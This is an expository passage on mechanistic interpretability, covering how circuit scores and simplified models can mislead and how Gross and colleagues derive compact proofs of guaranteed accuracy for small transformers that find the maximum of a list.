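*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit whose logit difference is about 3.5 times the full model's on sentences that invite an initial misreading. The circuit probably scores this high because it omits many parts that push towards the other reading. Leaving out parts that matter can therefore raise a score as well as lower it.

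More recently, Rai and colleagues found a problem that a better choice of ablation would not fix. They mixed two tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On their scale, 1 means the circuit matches the full model and 0 means it does no better than no circuit at all. The mixed circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. But the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the circuit for the boxes alone scored only 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit was mostly two mechanisms bundled together, which could not be inferred from its high scores.

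The same can happen within what looks like one task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants of a task, such as questions about the first object in a prompt and questions about the eighth. Each variant's circuit also worked for the other in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked for the other variant, and in 7 pairs neither did. They propose grouping examples by which parts of the network matter for each one before searching for circuits, though they treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

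### Simplified models on new inputs

An intervention tests an explanation only on the inputs used. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) examined how well a simplified model that matches the original on some inputs matches it on others. They trained two-layer transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. They simplified the queries and keys in the second layer, for example by singular value decomposition, and compared the simplified models' predictions with the originals'.

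With only four dimensions left, the simplified model gave the same answer as the original nearly 100% of the time on bracket patterns that had appeared in training. On new patterns it was often wrong, while the original was almost always right. The simplification seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, and lose finer detail that the original relied on.

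A different simplification erred in the other direction. When Friedman and colleagues gave all the attention to the highest-scoring token, the simplified model matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so using it to predict the original's performance there would give too high an estimate.

Similar gaps appeared in four-layer models that predict the next character of computer code. The models were trained on Java, and their simplified versions matched them less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go, though not on more deeply nested Java. The largest gaps came when the model had to repeat an earlier word. In one case, simplifying a single head that appeared to be an induction head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the other languages.

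Friedman and colleagues think that fitting the simplification to a wider range of inputs would close some of the gaps. This would not help with a feature that is faint in the data but still important, because methods like singular value decomposition keep the largest patterns and discard the rest. The objection applies only partly to the maximum-of-four model, because researchers can run a simplified version on every possible list of four numbers, which nobody can do for the inputs to a language model.

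### Rare failures in an average

Interventions usually produce an average over sampled inputs, which can hide failures even when the sample comes from the right distribution. A random sample of 10,000 lists has about an 86% chance of containing none of the 252 lists with three tokens exactly one below the maximum, where the idealised model's margin is smallest.

Swapping activity can make such cases even harder to see. If the hypothesis is that the head's output depends only on the maximum, causal scrubbing replaces the head's output on the list 51, 52, 51, 51 with its output on a random list whose maximum is 52. Only four of the 578,865 such lists contain three 51s. The replacement will nearly always come from an easier list, so the altered model may answer correctly where the original fails.

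Sampling does support a useful claim about the average. If an explanation's predictions hold on all 10,000 random lists, we can be 95% confident that they fail on fewer than about 0.03% of lists, which is enough for many purposes. Researchers can also search for hard inputs, and Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case alongside the average. But a search can miss failures, and the best guide to where to look is often the explanation being tested.

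Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, cite Miller and colleagues and Friedman and colleagues as evidence that the usual evaluations are too weak. They instead require an explanation to yield a guarantee that covers every input. One way to get this guarantee is pessimal ablation, which replaces the unexplained parts with the values that hurt performance most, so a lucky choice of replacement values can't make the explanation look better than it is.

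## Deriving a guaranteed accuracy from an explanation

Gross and colleagues set a harder test for explanations than checking them with interventions. If people understand how a network gets its answers, they should be able to prove how well it performs, and checking the proof should take less work than running the network on every input.

The most direct way to prove the maximum-of-four model's accuracy is to run it on all 16,777,216 lists and count the correct answers. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model. At the other extreme, we can prove that the accuracy is at least 0% without looking at the model, but this bound is vacuous, meaning too weak to be useful. A compact proof takes much less work to check than the brute-force proof but still gives a useful guarantee. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* treats the trade-off between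 the work of checking and the strength of the guarantee as a principled measure of how good an explanation is.

Most earlier work on verifying trained networks was only about whether small changes to a given input could change the output. Researchers usually answered this from the network's architecture alone. Gross and colleagues used what they had learned from the weights to derive a guarantee about performance over all inputs.

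### The form of the theorem

Every theorem in this approach has the same form:

expected score ≥ b

The expected score is the model's average score over the inputs, weighted by how likely each input is, and b is its guaranteed minimum. For the maximum-of-four model, every list is equally likely and the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the expected score is the accuracy. The same form of guarantee works for other scores and other ways of weighting the inputs.

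The proof has two parts. The first is a program that takes a model's weights and returns a number b. The second is a mathematical argument that b is never higher than the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights. Together with a record of the program running on one model's weights, the argument proves that this model's accuracy is at least b. In the brute-force proof, the program runs the model on every list and returns the fraction it gets right. The argument then takes one line, because that fraction is the accuracy by definition.

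The argument covers all possible weights for the architecture, so researchers only have to write it once. To get a guarantee for a newly trained model, they run the program again. The result will be valid but may not be useful. A program designed around one mechanism could return a guaranteed accuracy close to 0 for an accurate model that works differently.

### Why proof length means the cost of checking

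The proof consists of a mathematical argument, which fills some pages, and a record of the program's run, which includes every step of arithmetic. Even a list of the model's weights would be much longer than any reasonable argument, so Gross and colleagues approximate the length of the whole proof by the amount of computation the program needs. They estimate the number of floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication) and work out how that number grows with the size of the vocabulary and the length of the input list.

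In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross told the podcast host Filan that a compact proof is one that is quick to check, and that the time researchers spend studying the network is normally not counted. A proof can therefore include a number that was very hard to find, provided it is easy to verify. For example, when one of the proofs uses a singular value decomposition, Gross and colleagues count only the work of checking that the pieces have the right form and multiply back to the original table.

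This makes sense if the aim is to measure how much an explanation contains, since a lucky guess and a year of study can produce the same explanation. But it means a short proof does not necessarily save work. Gross told Filan that running the maximum-of-four model on every list takes about a minute and a half at most, which is surely far less time than the researchers spent finding a shorter proof. The saving in computation matters in practice only when there are too many inputs to try.

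One could instead measure the length of the explanation. Gross objects that "it outputs the maximum" would then be an excellent explanation of a perfect model, even though it describes only what the model computes, not how. Someone who knows only that sentence would still have to run the model on every list to confirm it. To confirm it with less work, they need to know something about how the model arrives at its answers.

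Measuring the computation needed to check a proof also closes a loophole in causal scrubbing. An explanation in which every part of the network matters gets a perfect score under causal scrubbing, because it leaves nothing to swap. As a proof, it amounts to brute force and saves no computation. Gross wanted a measure that was hard to game partly because AI systems may come to produce explanations automatically, and people will need a way to judge them.

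Someone who doesn't understand a model can still get a partial guarantee by running it on some of the inputs. If it is right on half of all lists, its accuracy is at least 50%, even if nobody tests the other half. This guarantee grows in proportion to the amount of computation, so an explanation is useful only if it gives a better guarantee for the same amount.

### Assuming the worst about unexplained parts

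The program gets its guarantee from pessimal ablation, which sets the unexplained parts of the network to their most harmful values. If the model still gives the right answer, it also does so with the real values, because they cannot be worse.

Doing this separately for every list would take at least as long as brute force, so the program groups the lists and tests a few artificial cases for each group, chosen to be at least as hard as any real list in it. Gross and colleagues call this a relaxation. The artificial cases can be impossible. In one, the head's attention follows the softmax weights when it handles tokens but goes entirely to one place in the list when it handles positions, which no real head could do. If the model fails an artificial case, it may still be right on every real list in the group, but the program must leave all of those lists out of its count.

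Getting a good guarantee takes skill in choosing where to assume the worst. Doing so for something small lowers the guaranteed accuracy only a little, but if the program assumed the worst about attention as a whole, the guarantee would be 0%.

### Reducing mixed lists to simpler ones

Gross and colleagues' cubic proof is so called because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. Its main step shows that if the model is right on certain simple lists, it must also be right on more complicated ones. This step is easiest to follow if we ignore positions at first and add them back afterwards.

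Fix the last token in the list, q, the maximum, m, and one wrong answer, w. Gross and colleagues call q the query token, because it determines how the head distributes its attention. For each token t in the list, define:

- A(t), the exponential of the attention score that q gives t, before softmax divides by the total.
- V(t), the OV entry of t for m minus its OV entry for w.
- D, the direct path's entry for m minus its entry for w, given last token q.

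The amount by which the logit for m exceeds the logit for w is then

D + [A(t₁)V(t₁) + A(t₂)V(t₂) + A(t₃)V(t₃) + A(t₄)V(t₄)] / [A(t₁) + A(t₂) + A(t₃) + A(t₄)]

The denominator makes this hard to work with, because replacing one token changes the attention on all the others. But the denominator is always positive, so multiplying by it doesn't change whether the result is positive or negative, and this is all that matters for whether the model prefers m to w. After multiplying, we get

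A(t₁)[V(t₁) + D] + A(t₂)[V(t₂) + D] + A(t₃)[V(t₃) + D] + A(t₄)[V(t₄) + D]

Each position now has one term, and once q, m and w are fixed, that term depends only on the token in that position.

We can check this on the invented numbers used earlier for the list 17, 52, 8, 30, where the wrong answer was 30. Setting A to 1, 16, 1 and 2 for the four tokens, in order, gives the attention weights 0.05, 0.80, 0.05 and 0.10. The direct path added 0.5 to the logit for 52 and 1.5 to the logit for 30, so D is −1. The four terms are −4, 320, −4 and −44, and their sum is 268. Dividing by the denominator, 20, gives the same margin as before, 13.4.

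Now compare this list with two simpler ones, 17, 52, 17, 30 and 8, 52, 8, 30. They have the same maximum and the same last token, but only one other kind of token. Gross and colleagues call such lists pure. To make the two lists differ, suppose that the term for token 17 is −10 and the term for token 8 is 2:

| List | Terms | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 17, 52, 17, 30 | −10 + 320 − 10 − 44 | 256 |
| 8, 52, 8, 30 | 2 + 320 + 2 − 44 | 280 |
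| 17, 52, 8, 30 | −10 + 320 + 2 − 44 | 268 |

The sum for the mixed list is the average of the sums for the two pure lists, because each pure list counts one token's term twice and the mixed list counts each token's term once. An average of positive numbers is positive, so if the model ranks 52 above 30 on both pure lists, it must also do so on the mixed list. The margins don't average this way, because each list has a different denominator.

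If the last token is the maximum, the list can contain three other tokens. The list 17, 8, 30, 52 is an average of three pure lists, one with three 17s, one with three 8s and one with three 30s. The same reasoning applies to every wrong answer, so a model that is right on all the pure lists is right on the mixed list too.

### Putting positions back

Position affects the model partly through the OV circuit, whose position part adds a small amount to each logit, depending on which places in the list receive attention. The program bounds this effect by pessimal ablation. For each maximum and wrong answer, it finds the place that most favours the wrong answer and assumes that this place gets all the attention. The true effect is a weighted average over the four places, so it can't be worse. The amounts are small enough that the assumption lowers the guaranteed accuracy only slightly.

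Position also changes the attention scores, multiplying each A(t) by a positive factor that depends on the token's position. A mixed list is still an average of pure lists, but the average gives more weight to tokens in positions with larger factors. The conclusion is the same as long as copies of the maximum and the last token stay where they are.

The program must still account for the order of the tokens in each pure list. The last token has to stay last, but copies of the maximum and of the third token can swap places. Swapping them moves weight from one term to another, and the sum changes linearly with the amount moved. Its lowest value must therefore occur at one of two extremes, where the copies of the maximum occupy either the places with the smallest factors or those with the largest. The program tests both and keeps the worse result. This saves little work with four numbers, but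 for a list of 20 numbers with nine copies of the third token, it reduces the arrangements to test from 92,378 to two.

### From cases to a guaranteed accuracy

For each combination of maximum, last token and number of other tokens, the program records which third tokens pass the test. Suppose the maximum is 52, the last token is 30 and the list has two other tokens below 52. Each of those two tokens has 52 candidates, from 0 to 51, and the maximum can be in any of three places, so there are 3 × 52² = 8,112 such lists. If 50 of the candidates pass, the model must be right on all 3 × 50² = 7,500 lists that use only those 50. The program adds up these counts over all combinations and divides by the total number of lists.

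This way of counting is conservative. If token 51 fails because the model might get 51, 51, 52, 30 wrong, the program also leaves out 51, 3, 52, 30, even though only one 51 competes with the maximum in that list.

The program also makes a worst-case assumption about wrong answers whenever there is a third token. It finds the most damaging wrong answer separately for the direct path and for each token, then adds up the damage as if it all came from the same wrong answer. Testing all 63 wrong answers for every combination of maximum, last token and third token would bring the number of checks back to the order of 64⁴, the number of lists. On the list 50, 52, 50, 51, for example, the 51 mostly promotes 51 and the 50s mostly promote 50, but the program treats them as promoting a single wrong answer. In the idealised model from earlier, this lowers the margin on that list from 10.5 to 8.0, before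 counting the direct path. Trained models are less regular, so the reduction could be larger.

### What the cubic proof saves

There are at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations of maximum, last token and third token, compared with 16,777,216 lists. Neither of the other tokens can be larger than the maximum, so only 87,360 combinations need testing. Each can require more than one test, depending on how many copies of the third token the list contains.

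Gross and colleagues estimate that the cubic proof takes about 2^25 operations and the brute-force proof about 2^47, or roughly 4 million times as many. This ratio is much larger than the reduction in cases, partly because the cubic proof's program multiplies out the QK, OV and direct-path tables once and then looks up entries, while brute force runs the whole model on each list. But their brute-force estimate also seems high. It implies about 8 million operations per list, while a rough count for a model with 8,320 weights gives about 65,000. By that count, brute force takes about 2^40 operations, and the cubic proof still takes about 30,000 times fewer.

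Averaged over the 151 models, the cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of 95.31%, and the true accuracy is 99.92%. With the same 2^25 operations, a proof that used no understanding of the model and only ran it on individual lists would cover about 500 lists by the rough count and guarantee an accuracy of 0.003%.

The guarantee still leaves out about 787,000 lists per model, but the models get only about 13,400 wrong on average, so more than 98% of the lists left out are ones the model gets right. Many of these probably have another token just below the maximum, because such lists have the smallest margins, which pessimistic assumptions can most easily erase.

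A random sample works better than a proof if the goal is only to estimate accuracy. Filan raised this alternative in the interview and suggested that proofs matter mainly when a model might behave very badly on a few inputs that are hard to find. Gross agreed and added that a proof also gives automated interpretability a target that is hard to fake.

Unlike a sample, a proof built from cases also uses a program to establish which lists the model is guaranteed to get right. If someone later uses the model on a different mix of lists, they can reweight the cases to get a new guarantee without a new proof. The new guarantee could be much weaker, and would be 0% if an adversary chose only lists that the program had left out.

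### Other models and longer lists

Gross and colleagues ran the cubic proof on all 151 maximum-of-four models. The guaranteed accuracies varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.87 percentage points. The argument ensures that every guarantee is valid, but not that every guarantee is high. Their consistency is evidence that training led all 151 models to similar solutions.

They then trained 604 more models on longer lists, including one group with a larger vocabulary, and used the same proof:

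| Task | True accuracy | Guaranteed accuracy | Brute-force operations | Cubic-proof operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 numbers from 0 to 63 | 0.9992 | 0.9531 | 2^47 | 2^25 |
| 5 numbers from 0 to 63 | 0.9990 | 0.941 | 2^54 | 2^26 |
| 10 numbers from 0 to 63 | 0.9988 | 0.914 | 2^86 | 2^28 |
| 10 numbers from 0 to 127 | 0.9972 | 0.882 | 2^96 | 2^31 |
| 20 numbers from 0 to 63 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 2^148 | 2^29 |

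Brute force is impossible for the longer lists. For 20 numbers, Gross and colleagues estimate that it would take about 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020. The cubic proof took less than two minutes. The true accuracies for lists of more than four numbers are estimated by sampling, but the guarantees don't depend on those estimates.

The guarantee falls from 95% to 88% as the list grows from 4 to 20 numbers, while true accuracy barely changes. The program assumes the worst about more tokens in a longer list, which probably explains much of the fall. The guarantees also vary more, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points for 20 numbers. The method handles longer lists with little computation, but it accounts for less of the models' success.

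These results are all for one task and one simple architecture. Later papers applied compact proofs to networks that do modular addition and other group operations.

### What the proof establishes about the explanation

The proof combines three terms in the expression A(t)[V(t) + D]. A(t) comes from attention, V(t) from the OV circuit, and D from the direct path. D is an advantage or handicap that the correct answer has regardless of where the head attends.

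The proof uses very little of the human explanation. The program never uses the observations that attention rises steadily with the size of the token or that attending to a token raises that token's logit. It looks up the entries in the tables and checks whether they add up to a correct answer. The argument is valid because of the architecture, in which a single softmax weights a sum of fixed table rows. Gross told Filan that this proof needs only one insight about the trained model, namely that it gets the right answer by attending to a single token, with everything else treated as error. In the paper, Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs up to this point explain little of what the model is doing.

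A guarantee of 95% therefore applies to the model's accuracy on this task, not to how well "it attends to larger tokens and copies them" describes the model. A model whose attention rose erratically with token size could get the same guarantee if its margins were large enough. The proof also does not show that this description is the only correct one, or the best, since someone with a different account of the weights could accept every step. To test the more detailed explanation, researchers need a shorter proof that has to rely on it.

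One objection to this approach is that it requires more than most explanations are meant to provide. Gross told Filan that current interpretability research does terribly when judged strictly by compact proofs, but reasonably well at discovering meaningful structure in networks. A proof has to cover everything that could go wrong as well as the mechanism that makes the network work. Gross compared this to explaining how a person grows and also having to show that nothing in the body acts like any known poison. A researcher could understand the growth without being able to rule out every poison. Failing to find a compact proof is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is wrong, though it shows that the explanation isn't enough to rule out failures.

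The guarantee is also not fully checked by computer. Gross and colleagues ran the program on a computer but proved on paper that its bound is valid for any weights. Gross said that a proof assistant, software that checks each step of a mathematical argument, could handle this part too. Until someone does this, the guarantee depends on people having found any mistakes in the argument and on the code matching it. A mistake that pushed the bound above the true accuracy would be obvious for lists of four numbers, where the true accuracy is known, but not for lists of 20, where it is unknown.

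The argument on paper also treats the weights and calculations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. A complete proof would have to bound the effect of rounding on both the program's result and the model's answers, which matters most when two logits are almost equal. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods can do this, but left it for future work.

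## Shorter proofs and errors that accumulate

The cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of 95%, but its program never uses the observation that attention rises with the size of a token. Gross and colleagues wanted to know whether a proof that used it could be even shorter. Gross told Filan that the team began each proof by fixing its length, then looked for the way to use that much computation that captured most of the model's behaviour. The cubic proof tests triples of a maximum, a last token and a third token. The next proof could loop only over pairs of tokens, so that the computation would grow with the square of the vocabulary size.

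No single technique stays within this compute limit and still gives a useful guarantee. Gross and colleagues combined several techniques and produced 100 different "sub-cubic" proofs by varying how they handled each part of the model.

### One test for all the small tokens

Much of the saving comes from no longer testing each possible third token separately. The OV rows of tokens well below the maximum hardly affect the margin, so the program can group all tokens that are at least a certain gap below the maximum.

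Suppose the maximum is 52, the last token is 30 and the gap is 3. The cubic program tests every token from 0 to 51 as the third token. The sub-cubic program runs one test, on an artificial token at least as harmful as any token from 0 to 49. If the model passes, it must be right on all 7,500 lists that contain one 52, end in 30 and have two other tokens in that range. The sub-cubic program runs one such test for each combination of maximum, last token and number of tokens below the maximum, which makes about 6,300 tests, compared with 87,360 triples in the cubic proof.

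The proof contains a table of gaps to use. The search for good gaps can take longer than brute force, but it doesn't count towards the proof's length. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the gaps were typically between 1 and 5. The proof counts any list with a smaller number inside the gap as a failure, even if the model gets it right. This rule alone leaves out about 6.9% of lists for this model.

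### Separate worst cases for attention, output and the direct path

Grouping the tokens is not enough to meet the budget. For each maximum and last token, the program would still have to compare the correct answer with 63 wrong ones, which brings the work back to about 64³ steps. To avoid this, it works out the worst case for each part of the model separately and then combines them:

lowest possible margin = a × L − (1 − a) × S − D

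Here a is the smallest share of attention that the maximum could receive, and L is the maximum's lead over the highest wrong answer in its own OV row. S is the largest gap between the highest and lowest entries in any small token's OV row, and D is the same gap in the direct path's row for the last token. The program also subtracts a small allowance for position. Each of these quantities depends on at most two tokens, so the program can compute it once and look it up.

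In the closely examined model, L is typically 7 and S is typically 43. If three other tokens are all two below the maximum, the maximum gets about 80% of the attention in the idealised model described earlier. The formula then gives 0.80 × 7 − 0.20 × 43, or about −3, so the test fails. If they are three below, the maximum gets 93% and the result is about 3.6 before accounting for the direct path. The gap therefore has to be at least 3 for such lists, and larger if the direct path's spread is more than 3.6.

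The combined worst case may be impossible. Among tokens 0 to 49, token 49 probably receives the most attention, but another token, say 12, may have the most damaging OV row. The program tests a token with the attention of 49 and the OV row of 12. Like the cubic program, it also adds up all the damage as if it came from one wrong answer.

### Averaging before taking the worst case

This treatment is especially wasteful for the direct path. Most of the wide spread D comes from the direct path's general tendency to raise larger numbers, which hardly depends on the last token. Gross and colleagues separate this common part from the rest with what they call the "mean+diff trick".

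Suppose a program needs the lowest value of f + g. Both depend on a shared variable, which can be A or B, and g also varies by 1 either way for some other reason:

| Shared variable | f | g | f + g |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 9 to 11 | 9 to 11 |
| B | 10 | −1 to 1 | 9 to 11 |

The true minimum of f + g is 9. Minimising f and g separately gives 0 for f, which requires A, and −1 for g, which requires B. These add up to −1, which is 10 below the true minimum.

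Now replace g by its average for each value of the shared variable, which is 10 for A and 0 for B. The lowest value of f plus this average is 10. The most that g falls below its average is 1, so the sum can't be lower than 10 − 1 = 9, which is the true minimum. In general,

min(f + g) ≥ min(f + average of g) + min(g − average of g)

The inequality always holds, so the trick can't make a proof invalid. The bound is good when g stays close to its average, but otherwise it can be worse than the bound from separate minimisation.

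In the maximum-of-four proof, the shared variable is the choice of wrong answer. The program averages the direct path over all last tokens, which leaves one row of 64 numbers, and adds that row to the maximum's OV row entry by entry. It then needs a worst-case bound only for the small differences between last tokens. The program treats attention in a similar way, because the last token has little effect on that either. This trick raises the average accuracy that the sub-cubic proof guarantees from 34.9% to 70.2%.

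### Replacing the attention table

The sub-cubic proof still computes the full QK table by multiplying four matrices, the query and key matrices and the embeddings on either side. Because the table is nearly rank one, the program can instead calculate the rank-one part exactly, using little compute, and bound how much the remainder could change any comparison between two attention scores.

Here the proof first uses the informal explanation. The rank-one part is what Gross and colleagues mean by attention to size, and in their view a proof this short could not give a useful guarantee without it. But the proof doesn't depend on every detail of the explanation. Gross told Filan that none of the proofs use the fact that attention scores rise in nearly a straight line.

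The average guarantees for all 151 models are:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Equivalent gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 0.953 | 2 |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 6 |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging trick | 0.349 | 16 |
| Low-rank QK | 0.675 | 7 |
| Quadratic QK | 0.316 | 17 |
| Low-rank direct path, using singular values only | 0.0000034 | None |

The last column roughly converts each guarantee into a gap. If a proof covered exactly the lists in which every smaller number was at least g below the maximum, it would cover ((65 − g)/64)⁴ of all lists. A gap of about 6 would give a guarantee of 70%. The models handle most lists with a gap of 1, so the shorter proofs don't cover many of the lists that the models get right.

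Replacing the QK table with its rank-one part plus an error bound lowers the guarantee by less than three percentage points. In the low-rank QK proof, the program can still multiply some of the four matrices together when it bounds the remainder. The quadratic QK proof forbids this, so the work on attention grows only in proportion to the number of weights, but the guarantee falls by more than half.

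A guarantee of 0.0000034 covers only about 57 of the 16,777,216 lists. These are probably lists of one number repeated four times, where how the model distributes its attention makes no difference. There are 64 such lists, and the models fail to copy roughly seven of the smallest numbers, which leaves about 57.

The sub-cubic proof takes about 2^21 operations, a sixteenth as many as the cubic proof, but the low-rank QK proof takes more, about 2^22. Avoiding the full table saves little computation with 64 tokens and vectors of 32 numbers. With 50,000 tokens and vectors of 1,000 numbers, it would reduce the computation for that step by a factor of about 50.

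Gross and colleagues made no comparable progress on the OV circuit, for which they had no short description. All their proofs multiply out the OV table, so every proof requires at least as much computation as that step.

### Counting what remains unexplained

Gross and colleagues measure how much understanding goes into a proof by counting its unexplained dimensionality. This is the number of free values someone would still need to describe the model's behaviour completely, if the structure the proof relies on is correct. They divide the proof into parts whose form they have explained and "black boxes" that the program only evaluates. A black box that assigns two numbers to each of 64 tokens counts as 128, and they add up the counts for all the black boxes.

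The brute-force proof treats the whole model as one black box. The model assigns 64 logits to each of 64⁴ lists, so the proof's unexplained dimensionality is 64⁵, or 2³⁰. The unexplained dimensionality is about 2¹⁴ for the cubic proof, close to the 12,800 entries in the five tables of the path decomposition, and about 2¹² for the low-rank QK proof.

Shorter proofs generally leave fewer dimensions unexplained, a correlation Gross and colleagues call suggestive. Part of the correlation follows from the definition, since the program has to evaluate every black box, and a bigger black box usually takes more computation. Nearly all of the drop in unexplained dimensions comes at the first step, from 2^30 to 2^14, where the proof depends on the architecture and hardly at all on what training produced. Findings from the trained weights account for the remaining factor of about four. That remaining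 drop is uneven, because the proof that simplifies both attention and the direct path leaves 2^13 dimensions unexplained, more than the proof that simplifies attention alone.

Gross and colleagues also tested whether a more accurate explanation gives a better guarantee when the length of the proof stays the same. The explanation is more accurate for models whose attention tables are closer to rank one, which they measured by dividing each table's largest singular value by its second largest. Across the 151 models, they compared this ratio with the share of the model's true accuracy that the proof guaranteed. For the proof that bounds the remainder by its largest singular value, the ratio accounts for 41% of the variation in that share (R² = 0.41). On the fitted line, the share rises by two percentage points for every 100 added to the ratio, which averages about 620.

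This is moderate evidence for a narrow claim. Some link is unavoidable, because the program subtracts an allowance that grows with the remainder, and a table closer to rank one has a smaller remainder. Gross and colleagues also report that this proof shows the clearest trend of those they plotted. For the same proof on models with longer lists, R² ranges from 0.22 to 0.42. The result shows that the guarantee depends on how well the description fits a particular model, as a measure of explanations should, but this may not hold for other tasks or other kinds of explanation.

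The pattern is reversed across proofs of different lengths, where the proofs that use more understanding guarantee less. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression. They used their understanding of the model to shorten the proofs, and each simplification discarded something real about it.

Trying many proofs can also reveal something about the network. For example, replacing every row of the direct path with the average row barely changes the guarantee, which confirms that the direct path depends little on the last token. But Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs gave them no new kind of insight into the model.

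### Why small errors add up

Suppose a calculation contains 10,000 independent errors, each equally likely to be 0.01 or −0.01. Most of them cancel out. The typical size of their sum grows with the square root of their number, so it is about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. Without a proof that they cancel, a worst-case guarantee has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives 10,000 × 0.01 = 100.

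The same thing happens when a program bounds a product of matrices without multiplying them. Suppose one row of the product is the row (3, 0) minus another row, also (3, 0). The result is (0, 0), so its two entries are equal. A program that uses only the spread within each row can't tell that the rows cancel, so it has to add the two spreads of 3 and allow for a difference of 6.

In the closely examined model, what remains of the QK table after removing its main patterns is tiny. The largest difference it makes between two scores in the same row is 1.85, before division by √32. In the seminar slides *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross compares this value with several bounds on it, and the later paper adds another. The last column below converts each figure into steps of token size, using the average slope of 1.22 per step.

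| How the program bounds the remainder | Largest difference allowed | Steps of token size |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying out all four matrices (true value) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiplying some matrices, then adding row spreads | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| Largest singular value of each matrix | 43 | 6 |
| Adding row spreads without multiplying any matrices | 97 | 14 |
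| Overall size of each matrix | 2,732 | 396 |

The "overall size" in the last row is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It takes little computation, but it contains no information about direction.

An allowance of 0.8 steps explains why the low-rank QK proof loses so little. With an allowance of 14 steps, the maximum must be much larger than every other number before the program can verify that the maximum gets the most attention, which is consistent with the quadratic proof's guarantee of about 32%. An allowance of 396 steps makes the guarantee trivial, because numbers in a list differ by at most 63, so no list with two different numbers could pass.

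Gross and colleagues met the same problem when they replaced each weight matrix with a rank-one approximation. Each approximation had only a small error, but errors in one matrix pass through the next, and in the worst case the largest error in each matrix lines up exactly with the largest error in the one after it. Allowing for that case gave a bound orders of magnitude above the true error. The only way they knew to rule out such an alignment was to multiply the matrices, which they were trying to avoid.

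The real errors look much more like noise than like a worst case. When Gross and colleagues filled the four leftover matrices with random values of the same typical size, the largest difference in a row averaged 1.31. Small errors are therefore expected from matrices like these and don't require luck in the trained weights. The actual value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations above the random average, so the remainder does have some structure. The errors are larger for larger tokens. The researchers suspect this is because the gap between the maximum and the next-largest number is usually wider when the maximum is large, so a little noise does less harm.

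These results complicate the use of proof length as a measure of understanding. Gross concludes in his slides that failing to shorten a proof means lacking mechanistic understanding. This seems right for the OV circuit, because the models copy tokens in some definite way that nobody has described. It is less convincing for the attention noise. The tendency of random errors to cancel is a good reason why the noise is harmless, but it is a statistical reason and guarantees nothing about one particular set of weights. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, human-readable explanation of why such errors don't build up. Gross also asks in the slides whether anyone wants an explanation of the noise at all.

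Gross told Filan that essentially all of the work in these proofs goes into error terms, and that the calculation for the idealised model takes very little. A weak guarantee may therefore reflect the difficulty of bounding noise more than the quality of the explanation.

Filan objected that multiplying a few matrices takes little compute compared with running a model on every input. Gross agreed, and said that this holds even in large networks as long as nothing comes between the matrices. With non-linear layers in between, the matrices can't be collapsed into one table, and checking every way the errors could interact takes about as much work as running the model on every input. In the maximum-of-four model, the researchers can always multiply the matrices, so they can see exactly how much looser each bound becomes when it takes less compute.

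### Changing the network to fit the proof

In the 2025 interview, Gross proposed altering the network to deal with noise. The simplest case is noise that does nothing useful, like the remainder of the QK table. Gross believed that replacing the QK circuit with its rank-one part even improves the maximum-of-four model. Further training could suppress such noise until the worst case is small enough to tolerate, and Gross was advising projects trying this.

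Suppression won't work when the noise in one calculation comes from parts of the network that are doing something important elsewhere. For these cases, Gross suggested making accidental cancellation systematic, which computer scientists call derandomisation. Random vectors with many coordinates are almost always nearly at right angles, so they interfere very little. But confirming this for a particular set means comparing every pair, and 10,000 vectors form about 50 million pairs. If the vectors instead follow a rule, a short argument about the rule can limit the overlap between all of them at once. Gross hoped to rearrange networks in a similar way, so that their design would guarantee what had worked only on average.

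Gross presented derandomisation as a direction for research that had not yet been shown to work on a trained network. As with suppression, the guarantee applies only to the altered network, so developers must either deploy that network and accept any loss of performance, or deploy the original without a proof. Gross thought this could be worthwhile where the stakes are extremely high, but did not expect useful proofs about ordinary deployed models that had not been trained to be easier to interpret.

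Filan suggested leaving the network unchanged and computing a random sample of the entries in the leftover product. If all of them were small, the rest would probably be small too. Gross liked the idea and was looking for someone to work on it, though it would make the conclusion about the noise highly probable rather than certain.

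## Estimating accuracy from structure without a proof

Almost all the work in Gross and colleagues' proofs goes into bounding error terms, and much of it is unnecessary if one estimates those terms instead. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that looks for ways to predict the behaviour of AI systems from their internals, judges explanations by estimates of this kind. According to ARC's *AlgZoo*, which introduced a collection of small trained networks in January 2026, an explanation of a network amounts to a mechanistic estimate of its loss or accuracy, meaning one deduced from the network's structure rather than generalised from its answers on sample inputs.

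ARC supported Gross and colleagues' work on compact proofs, but considers guarantees unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains that a proof has to rule out coincidences in how the parts of a network interact, even where the interactions have nothing to do with how the network gets its answers. Someone making an estimate can assume there are no such coincidences until one is found. For example, nobody knows of a reason for one decimal digit of π to be more common than another, so the obvious estimate is that a tenth of them are zeros, although proving this is extremely hard.

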